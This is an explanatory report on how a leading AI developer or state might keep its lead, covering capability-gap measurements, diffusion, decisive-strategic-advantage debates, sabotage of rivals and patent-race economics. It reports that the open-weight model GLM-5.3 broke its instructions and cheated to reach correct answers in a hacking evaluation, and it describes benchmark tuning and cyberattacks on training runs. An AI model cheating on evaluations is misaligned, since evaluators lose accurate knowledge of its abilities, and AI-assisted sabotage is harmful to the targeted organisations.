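# How an AI Leader Could Keep Its Lead: Security, Sabotage and Control of Scarce Resources

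## What an AI lead is and how rivals close it

An AI lead is the margin by which one developer's or state's most capable AI surpasses those of its rivals. The developer or state that is ahead is the leader, and those behind it are followers. These terms describe only their relative positions in AI capability at a given moment, so a follower may be richer than the leader or better at using AI. The capability gap is the distance between them on a chosen scale. So far, followers have matched each of the leader's advances before long, usually within a year or so, because methods spread, employees change jobs and followers do their own research. A leader would like to prevent this, and a very capable AI may give it new ways to try.

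### Who leads at the end of 2026

Among companies, three American developers share the lead: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their order varies by month and by test. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, according to *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed both on November 9, according to a later issue (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists OpenAI's next model beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

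Some other tests rank different models first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of high-value work such as chip design, finance and law. On the website Arena, users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. In mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places there and Fable 5.2 was only seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

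The lead between countries is steadier. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. That figure is a calendar lag, meaning the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The best Chinese model ranked 22nd in the Arena votes of November 2026, which fits this pattern. Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. Alibaba said that its new Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Anthropic's current model, on coding tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Stanford's AI Index found that the performance gap had almost closed, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

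The two countries also differ in how many developers they have near the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery firm and an offshoot of a hedge fund, so the failure of one or two would not remove China from the frontier. An American leader that wanted to slow China would have to slow many separate organizations. It is also unclear whether they are all pursuing the same goal. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities).

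### What a leader has that others lack

Compute is the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Each use of the finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own research, takes additional compute. Compute can't be copied like a file, and it is unevenly distributed. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

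Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy can run the model without repeating the research or the training. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But a copy does not make its holder the leader's equal. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how rival states might respond to each other's AI programs, Oscar Delaney observes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing with the United States even if both had the same models.

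Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, such as a way to prepare data or a training recipe that wastes less computation. Unlike weights, many of them are simple enough for a researcher to remember. They also stay useful longer, since a stolen method may improve every model a follower trains afterwards, while stolen weights give the follower only one model.

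Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer permanently gives up control over who runs it. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. In one experiment, Epoch researchers had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Working alone in an offline test environment, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each.

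### How followers catch up

A follower can make progress through its own research, without any knowledge from the leader. This progress is written *a* in the models of later sections. Gul recounts that Meituan, the food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and that within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Heavy use doesn't prove frontier ability, and no developer starts from nothing, but the case shows that a newcomer got a long way without the leader's hardware.

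Everything else that helps a follower catch up is diffusion, the flow of knowledge from leader to follower by any route, legal or not. Researchers publish papers, so a rival can quickly read what took a year to discover. Staff who leave for competitors take their experience with them, including knowledge of what failed, which papers seldom record. Followers copy by studying a product, building on open weights, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. They also learn from a product's release alone that something is possible and therefore worth funding. Some steal knowledge by using spies, bribing employees or hacking the leader's computers.

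The diffusion rate, written δ, is the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month. If the gap is ten points on some scale and δ is 0.1, the follower gains one point from diffusion that month, on top of any gains from its own research. A follower far behind has more to learn from the leader than one close behind, so in this simple picture it gains faster.

That picture takes *a* and δ as given, but the leader may be able to change them. It might use its AI to slow its followers down, and so keep a lead that better research alone would not keep. If it could, the usual tendency might reverse, because a larger gap would give the leader a stronger tool for holding others back, which would widen the gap further.

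### Decisive strategic advantage and the gradualist reply

How much this matters depends on what a lead is worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the extreme answer in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a project's technological and other advantages when they are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". His view rests on a scenario, shared with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single project's AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement speeds up the next. A head start of weeks could then become an enormous capability gap before anyone else reached the same point.

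Versions of the idea have since moved into policy. In an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz finds close equivalents in two 2024 essays. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner expects whoever leads on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) to completely dominate everyone who lacks it.

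The opposing view is associated with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he adopted it from the economist Robin Hanson and added his own arguments. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. He expects the earlier AI to have already transformed the economy and given its owners nearly as much military power as the later one would. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that already had many systems almost as good.

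People who cite Christiano often conclude from this that nobody can get far ahead, because many projects innovate at once, trade and theft spread the results, and the others can gang up on a frontrunner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo accepts the gradual picture but disputes the conclusion. A common objection is that a runaway leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a toy model in which each project makes some innovations public and hoards others, and can use all the public ones plus its own hoard.

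Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a month, nine rivals make 10 each, and everyone publishes half. That adds 51 published innovations a month, which everyone can use. The leader also has 6 new secrets of its own, for a total of 57, while each rival has 5, for a total of 56. The leader's lead over each rival therefore grows by one innovation a month, even though the rivals together make 90 to its 12. But if one of the leader's secrets leaks to a rival each month, its lead over that rival stops growing, and if two leak, the lead shrinks. In this example, the leader's advantage in research matters far less than how well it keeps its secrets.

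Kokotajlo then asks how long a lead would have to be. He argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. Christiano has compared the coming period to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, which would shorten a 30-year lead to between 3 years and about 4 months. Kokotajlo thinks there is at least a 30% chance that some project would reach a decisive advantage in such a world. He calls this an argument by analogy and is not very sure of it.

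The arithmetic is also shaky. In his main scenario, spying, sales and leaks cut the lead from a year to six months, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months amount to only 5 to 50 years, and they reach 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. So the conclusion depends on progress being near the fast end of the range or on the leader losing less of its lead, and a leader might try to bring about the second.

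An AI lead may not be enough to dominate the world. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still did not get the governments it wanted. Delaney adds that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize all of a rival's nuclear weapons before some were launched. These are good reasons to distinguish a lasting lead from a decisive one. A company or state could stay ahead for a decade, with large profits and much influence, without coming near world domination.

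### Three groups of means

A leader that wants to slow its followers can block knowledge, harm their work, or take the inputs they need.

Blocking knowledge covers guarding against theft, publishing less, restricting what departing staff may pass on, and limiting who may use the best models and how. It lowers δ but does not affect a follower's own research. It also reduces the leader's income, because a company that keeps its best work to itself sells less of it. In his follow-up, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo lists this loss of income among the factors that might shorten a lead.

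Harming rivals' work means sabotage, which is deliberate action to slow a project or make it fail. Delaney lists cyberattacks on training runs, cut cables and hidden malicious code that would leave a developer unable to trust its own model. He expects that a state with a large enough lead in AI could use that lead to interfere with its adversaries' AI development. Most of his analysis, however, concerns attacks on the leader by a follower that fears being left behind. Sabotage lowers *a*, and it may also lower δ, since a team busy repairing its systems learns less from others.

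Taking scarce inputs means getting the chips, electricity, building sites or researchers that a follower would otherwise have. It includes preemptive purchase, which is buying a scarce input partly so that rivals cannot have it. A state can also deny inputs by banning their export, but followers look for ways around such bans. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

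These categories overlap. Hiring a rival's best researcher, for example, both takes an input and brings in knowledge. Kokotajlo's follow-up mentions that big companies with a technical lead often lobby for rules that make entry harder for others. Such lobbying is closest to taking inputs, because it raises what a newcomer must spend. Some of these methods are already in use. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

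### A company's lead and a state's lead

Companies and governments can legally use different methods. A company may keep its methods secret, refuse customers, outbid rivals for chips and hire their staff, within the limits of contract, employment and competition law. Breaking into a competitor's network or stealing its trade secrets is a crime in the United States and most other countries. A government can ban exports, refuse visas and order its intelligence services to break into foreign computers. Those break-ins are lawful under its own law, but they are crimes under the target country's law and may also violate international law.

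A country's lead and a company's lead can also conflict. The American lead over China has lasted for years, while the top company has changed within weeks, so much of what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google might do to stay ahead would harm the other two. If one of them buys up chips that an American competitor needs, that does nothing for the country's position and may weaken it. Analysts often set this conflict aside. Delaney, for example, grants that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, but treats the country as a single actor because Washington would probably step in if China attacked. Short of such a crisis, the organization with the best AI is not the one with the legal power to use it against foreign rivals.

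## How a lead is measured, and why it can shrink

The size of an AI lead can be stated in three ways. On a graph of both developers' progress over time, the capability gap is the vertical distance between the two curves, counted in points on some scale. The calendar lag is the horizontal distance, counted in months. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. The graph does not show the catch-up time, because it depends on what the follower would do in that hypothetical case.

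These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the leader has 100 points and the follower has 90. The leader has been gaining 2 points a month, so it passed 90 five months ago. The follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader's new products. Without new products to copy, it would gain only 1 point a month and need ten months to reach 100. Then research speeds up everywhere, and for ten months the leader gains 5 points a month and the follower 4.5.

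| | At the start | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 100 | 150 |
| Follower's score | 90 | 135 |
| Capability gap | 10 points | 15 points |
| Calendar lag | 5 months | 3 months |
| Catch-up time | 10 months | 15 months |

The follower can truthfully announce that it has cut its lag from five months to three while the leader truthfully announces that its capability lead has grown by half. The calendar lag is the right measure for predicting when the leader's current abilities will be widely available. The capability gap matters more in a direct contest, such as one side's AI attacking computers that the other side's AI defends. A leader considering a pause needs to know the catch-up time, which depends on the follower's own research *a* and the diffusion rate δ.

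### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough to dominate the world, but part of his argument failed because of a mix-up between two such measures. Its historical basis was the power of a 30-year lead since the Industrial Revolution. He expressed that power in Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

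Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common in technology, so a lot depended on whether a leader could hold one for several years. He thought it could, partly because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. He also did not expect the pressure to earn money to grow that much. The AI company DeepMind had never made a profit when he wrote, and he thought a leader could operate on money from investors or a government for about five years.

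He also considered whether the other projects could unite against the leader and share their research. He expected this to be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would in effect be another project, which might itself come to dominate.

His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* has a table of forces that shorten or lengthen a lead. Two shorten it: a project loses income by hoarding, and its knowledge escapes through spies, hackers, leaks and defecting staff. Four lengthen it: only the hoarder can use what it hoards, large companies find ways to slow their competitors, a known leader attracts talent and investment more easily, and a product with more users may generate more data for improving it. From this table alone, he thought a lead was more likely to lengthen than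 to shorten.

Later in the same review, the reviewer withdrew that judgment because he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. To separate the two, he returned to his model of projects that hoard or publish their ideas and added the assumption that a project discovers new ideas faster when it has more ideas to use.

Suppose first that every project hoards all its ideas and that each project's stock doubles every year. The leader has 200 ideas and its rival has 100, so the lead is 100 ideas, or one year. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The lead is now 800 ideas, but still one year, because the rival needs another year to reach 1,600. In general, if the leader's stock *N* grows at a steady rate *k* and the rival follows the same path *T* years later, the lead in ideas is *N*(1 − e^(−*kT*)), which grows in proportion to *N* while *T* stays fixed.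 Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the first car stays three seconds ahead.

Now suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from public discoveries that anyone can use and 10 from its own work. The rival gains the same 90 and 9 of its own. The leader starts 100 ideas ahead, which is again a one-year lead. Then progress speeds up tenfold, so the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and the rival 990. After a year at that pace, the leader is 110 ideas ahead, but the rival can now gain that many in about 40 days. In the car analogy, most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally.

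So a lead in time can shrink by nine-tenths without any theft or leak. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that its rival lacks, and it is adding only ten a year. The lead in the 2019 model, which grew by one innovation a month, has the same weakness, since each innovation represents less time as everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a period is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century.

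A reader asked him whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all. He replied that maybe it did, and called his model "a bit janky". His own starting point was that dominance takes less time when progress is faster. By that standard, 40 days at tenfold speed equal about 400 days at the old speed, so the lead in the example has grown slightly, from 100 ideas to 110. But if dominance takes 30 years of progress at the old rate, or 3,000 ideas, the leader is still almost as far from it as before. Whether the lead is measured in time or in ideas, faster progress doesn't by itself turn an ordinary company's lead into a decisive one.

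The result changes if the leader makes a large share of all progress by itself. Kokotajlo thinks that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. He quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but that a smaller entity such as a company could not. One way for a leader to protect a lead measured in time is therefore to raise the share of progress that its followers cannot use.

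### Measured gaps

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts AI models on a common scale, so the gaps between them can be measured even if they did not all take the same tests. The original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) about 150, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) 174. Most published gaps are between open-weight and closed models. Because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, these figures also roughly indicate the gap between China and the United States.

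In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. That is the horizontal gap. The vertical gap averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely between models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a time.

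Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, Epoch AI recomputed all scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. On average, open-weight models lagged by four months and 8 points. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher.

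Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released on April 20, 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old and scored 153.5. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, so it may be as good as models newer than Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of rule can add two months to the measured lead, which is more than the increase from three months to four between the two studies.

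Epoch AI's estimate of China's average lag, about seven months since 2023, is longer because it includes a period when the best open-weight models were American and Chinese models were much further behind. Since the summer of 2024, comparing only Chinese open-weight models has made little difference to the result.

Estimates from the second half of 2026 range from about three months to nine. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Ahmed gave the nine-month figure on November 27 as a warning about where the gap is heading. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo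 was 177.

The lag on a single day can differ a good deal from the average lag. When the leader releases a much better model, the capability gap widens immediately, but the lag in days stays the same that day, because it is counted from the date the leader passed the follower's current level. The lag grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model. Raschka's 93 days and Epoch's four months may therefore describe much the same situation.

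Some reports give the lead as a percentage rather than in months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported that China's top models had narrowed the performance gap to around 3%, the lowest on record. This capability gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising. Three percent might be a few weeks of progress on a test where models are improving quickly, or most of a year on one where they are already close to the maximum.

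### Different gaps for different skills

A follower can lag further in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which collects the group's studies, reports an overall lag of four months but a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

Analysts have studied hacking in the most detail, because defenders want to know how long they have before attackers can download the best tools. Epoch AI built a separate cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). The best open-weight model on this index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

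The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported in July a slightly shorter lag for the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or analyzing a program, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The second is a simulated attack on a whole network. In one simulation, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

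AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. Still, both lags were shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

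GLM-5.3 soon matched at least part of that jump. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced that ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier, a gap that agrees fairly well with Barry's estimate.

Even within hacking, the gap depends on the task. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests whether they can turn flaws into attacks, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a third test, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

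### Why the true gaps are uncertain

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark by trying many changes and keeping those that raise its score, or by letting test questions get into the training data. This raises the score more than the underlying skill. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, because those models tend to do worse than closed ones on benchmarks with private questions.

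The size of a measured lead may depend heavily on whether the benchmarks are public or private. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026 measured how long open-weight models took to match a score after a closed model first reached it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them in January 2025, 4.3 months later. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

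Tuning may not explain all of that difference. People who run private tests often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, to keep the questions from the models' developers, and some hosts run the models slightly badly. Testers also usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score. Closed developers have also had some access to a few of the private benchmarks. These problems all make open-weight models seem further behind than they are. But the public and private results come from entirely separate tests, and both show a gap that was smallest around January 2025 and then grew.

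Models can also cheat during the test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the security company Irregular evaluated GLM-5.3's hacking skills, the model broke its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. Such scores overstate what a model can do under the rules, though an attacker may not care how the model gets its results.

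Measurements of the lead can also miss unreleased models. Epoch AI can rate only models with enough public benchmark results, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best ones, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The best public models may therefore be well behind the best that exist. Followers hold models back too, and Z.ai at first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

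The calendar lag is distorted when the leader and the follower wait different lengths of time between finishing a model and releasing it. If both wait three months, the lag between releases equals the lag between finished models. If the leader waits five months and the follower one, the true lag is four months longer than the public one, so a public lag of four months would mean a true lag of eight.

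Better data on releases would still not give the catch-up time. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that people deciding whether American companies can safely slow down should ask how large the gap would be if those companies did. They divide the abilities of Chinese models into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, spying, returning researchers and the use of American models in research.

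If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would keep making progress through their own research, but they would have fewer new American advances to draw on. Two followers with the same four-month lag could therefore take very different amounts of time to catch up. One that relied mainly on its own research might catch up in a few months, while one that relied mainly on distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, might take years. Their benchmark scores would not show which method each had relied on.

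## Race models from the economics of innovation

Since about 1980, economists have modeled how followers make discoveries and copy leaders, usually with two companies that compete for a patent or try to cut their production costs. Each model's conclusions about how long leads last depend heavily on how it assumes a follower catches up.

### Patent races

In a patent race, firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery gets most of the reward. In many early models, a firm's past research had no effect on its present chance of success. No firm could be ahead, so they all kept spending until one won. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that past research improves a firm's later chance of success. They found that even a tiny head start can make a rival give up in their model.

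Their simplest model has two firms. Each pays a fixed cost for every month of research, and its chance of making the discovery rises with experience. The prize is large enough to repay one firm, but not two that both stay to the end. Firm 1 starts slightly earlier, so it is the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even against an active rival. From then on it will never quit, while firm 2 still expects a loss and has to drop out. Firm 2 can foresee this, so it never starts. It might have made the discovery first by luck, but the chance is too small to justify the cost of the research.

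This result holds only if the follower cannot leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader in useful knowledge. Fudenberg and colleagues restore competition by splitting the research into stages. If the discovery requires a preliminary breakthrough, the trailing firm may make it first, and the former leader may then quit.

A firm that has fallen behind may also keep racing if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. In another of their models, firms must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, and it learns what its rival did only in the next period. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, however valuable the prize. A firm that is one step behind may gamble on taking two steps, hoping that the leader has taken only one.

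Suppose the prize is worth 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, so the leader may take a double step for safety. In equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy, the leader takes the single step 30% of the time and the follower quits 80% of the time. The follower draws level only if it takes a double step while the leader takes a single one. This happens 6% of the time, and a coin toss then decides the winner. Being one step behind cuts the follower's chance of winning from 50% to 3%. If firms see each other's moves sooner, even smaller leads are enough to make a follower quit.

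In papers from 1985 and 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers let firms choose any level of effort and studied how that effort changes as one firm pulls ahead and the other catches up. *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) says that in models of this kind, a large gap discourages research by both firms, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader has little to fear.

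AI followers have mostly not given up. One likely reason is that a developer a few months behind the leader can still sell its models. The patent-race result would apply better if one discovery brought a decisive strategic advantage. In patent-race models, a lead deters followers only if they know about it, so a leader that hides its progress loses some of that deterrence.

### The step-by-step model

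A race without a finish line resembles AI more closely. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models such a race, in which each industry has two firms that keep improving their technology one step at a time. Each step divides a firm's production cost by γ, a number greater than 1, so a firm that is *n* steps ahead has costs γ^(−*n*) times its rival's.

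Profits depend on this gap and on how readily customers switch between the two products. If the products are identical, the leader earns a share 1 − γ^(−*n*) of what customers spend, and the follower earns nothing. Aghion and colleagues set γ at 1.135 to match American growth after the Second World War. The leader then earns 12% of spending when it is one step ahead, 47% at five steps and 72% at ten. An eleventh step adds only about 3 percentage points, so the leader has less and less reason to extend its lead.

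A firm that puts effort *x* into research moves up an average of *x* steps a month, at a cost of β*x*²/2, where β sets how expensive research is. The follower catches up at the rate *x* + *h*, where *h* is the imitation rate, or how fast it would catch up without doing any research. The imitation rate is higher when patents and other legal barriers are weaker.

In the basic model, one success closes the whole gap, whatever its size. Imitation therefore closes an average share *h* of the gap each month, so *h* plays the same role as the diffusion rate δ. The follower's own effort is less like *a*, because that effort gains more ground the further behind the follower is.

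How hard a leader works depends on *V*ₙ, the value of being *n* steps ahead. With *r* for the interest rate, πₙ for profit, *x*ₙ for the leader's effort and *x*₋ₙ for the follower's, that value satisfies

*rV*ₙ = πₙ + *x*ₙ(*V*ₙ₊₁ − *V*ₙ) + (*x*₋ₙ + *h*)(*V*₀ − *V*ₙ) − β*x*ₙ²/2.

The leader earns its profit and pays for its research. It may gain another step or lose its whole lead. Its best research effort is (*V*ₙ₊₁ − *V*ₙ)/β, the gain from one more step divided by the cost parameter. Imitation lowers the value of a lead, because a higher *h* makes the leader more likely to lose it.

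### What happens when imitation gets harder

The effect of *h* is easiest to see if a lead can never exceed one step, so that the firms are either neck and neck or one step apart. Let *x*₀ be the effort of each firm when they are level, and *x*₋₁ the follower's effort when they are not. Either firm can break a tie, so ties end at the rate 2*x*₀. Leads end at the rate *x*₋₁ + *h*. In the long run, the share of time that the firms spend neck and neck is

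(*x*₋₁ + *h*) / (2*x*₀ + *x*₋₁ + *h*).

Suppose *x*₀ is 10% a month, *x*₋₁ is 5% and *h* is 15%. The firms are then level half the time. If neither firm changed its effort, cutting *h* to 5% would leave them level a third of the time, and cutting it to zero would leave them level a fifth of the time.

But firms do change their effort. The table gives the equilibrium for four values of *h*, with an interest rate of 1% a month and profits chosen so that the row for 15% matches the numbers above.

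| Imitation rate *h* (monthly) | Effort of each level firm | Follower's effort | Share of time level | Average length of a lead | Advances of the best technology per 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5% | 10.9% | 22% | 9.2 months | 8.5 |
| 5% | 15.4% | 8.3% | 30% | 7.5 months | 9.3 |
| 15% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 50% | 5.0 months | 10.0 |
| 50% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 87% | 1.9 months | 6.9 |

Easy imitation speeds up progress by closing gaps, because two level firms both push the best technology forward. But it also weakens the reward for leading, so each firm does less research. Progress in this example is therefore fastest at a moderate *h*. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the cases they computed, except when competition was very strong and even a little imitation could slow growth.

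The length of the lead matters more to a leader that wants to stay ahead. With *h* at 15%, the average lead lasts five months. If the leader stopped all imitation and the follower's effort stayed at 5%, the average lead would last 20 months. In the table it lasts only nine, because the follower more than doubles its own research. Catching up is now worth more to the follower, since any lead it wins afterwards will also be safe from imitation. A leader that reduces diffusion may therefore lead its followers to do more research of their own, which cancels part of the benefit.

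Aghion and colleagues also tried a version in which catching up gets harder as the gap grows. They multiplied the follower's rate by e^(−ξ*n*), where ξ sets how quickly the difficulty increases. If ξ is 0.2, a follower one step behind keeps 82% of its normal rate, one five steps behind keeps 37%, and one ten steps behind keeps 14%. Leaders then do more research, because each extra step also makes them harder to catch. Followers do less research, and the firms spend less time level with each other.

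In another version, the follower can copy only what the leader has put on the market. The leader may then shelve an invention so that the follower cannot examine it, but in the cases computed it does so only when it is two or more steps ahead.

### Protection that depends on the gap

Aghion and colleagues suggested that patents should protect large leads less than small ones, because a firm far ahead already faces little competition. Acemoglu and Akcigit tested this idea in a model where the rate at which a leader loses its patent protection depends on the size of its lead. They found that the best policy for the whole economy protected large leads more than small ones.

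Giving the largest leads more protection also motivates firms with smaller leads, because they can gain that protection by moving further ahead. A firm one step ahead has more reason to work for a second step if its protection would be stronger there than if it would be the same at both. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this a "trickle-down" effect. In their main model, the best policy raised annual growth from 1.86% to 2.04%, which would make output about 9% higher after 50 years. Weakening protection equally for all leads reduced growth.

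Acemoglu and Akcigit mention a possible real example, the antitrust suit that the US government brought against Microsoft in May 1998. Afterwards, research spending by ten other large information technology companies seemed to fall relative to the industry average, even though these companies might have gained from a weaker Microsoft. The suit may have made a dominant position look less safe and therefore less worth pursuing. Acemoglu and Akcigit acknowledge that something else could have caused the fall.

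In the model, a government decides how much protection each lead gets. In AI, a similar pattern might arise if a leader's own systems made a large lead easier to defend than a small one. Developers slightly ahead would then have an extra reason to race for a larger lead. The economy might not benefit as it does in the model, because that benefit depends on rivals being able to easily copy a developer with a small lead, and that developer would prevent copying if it could.

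### Slower diffusion in the American economy

Some economists think that *h* has already fallen across much of American business. Akcigit and Ates (2020) list several changes since the early 1980s: a few firms hold more of each market, price markups and profits have risen, and workers receive a smaller share of output. A fall in *h* would help explain these changes, because leaders would stay ahead longer and could charge more.

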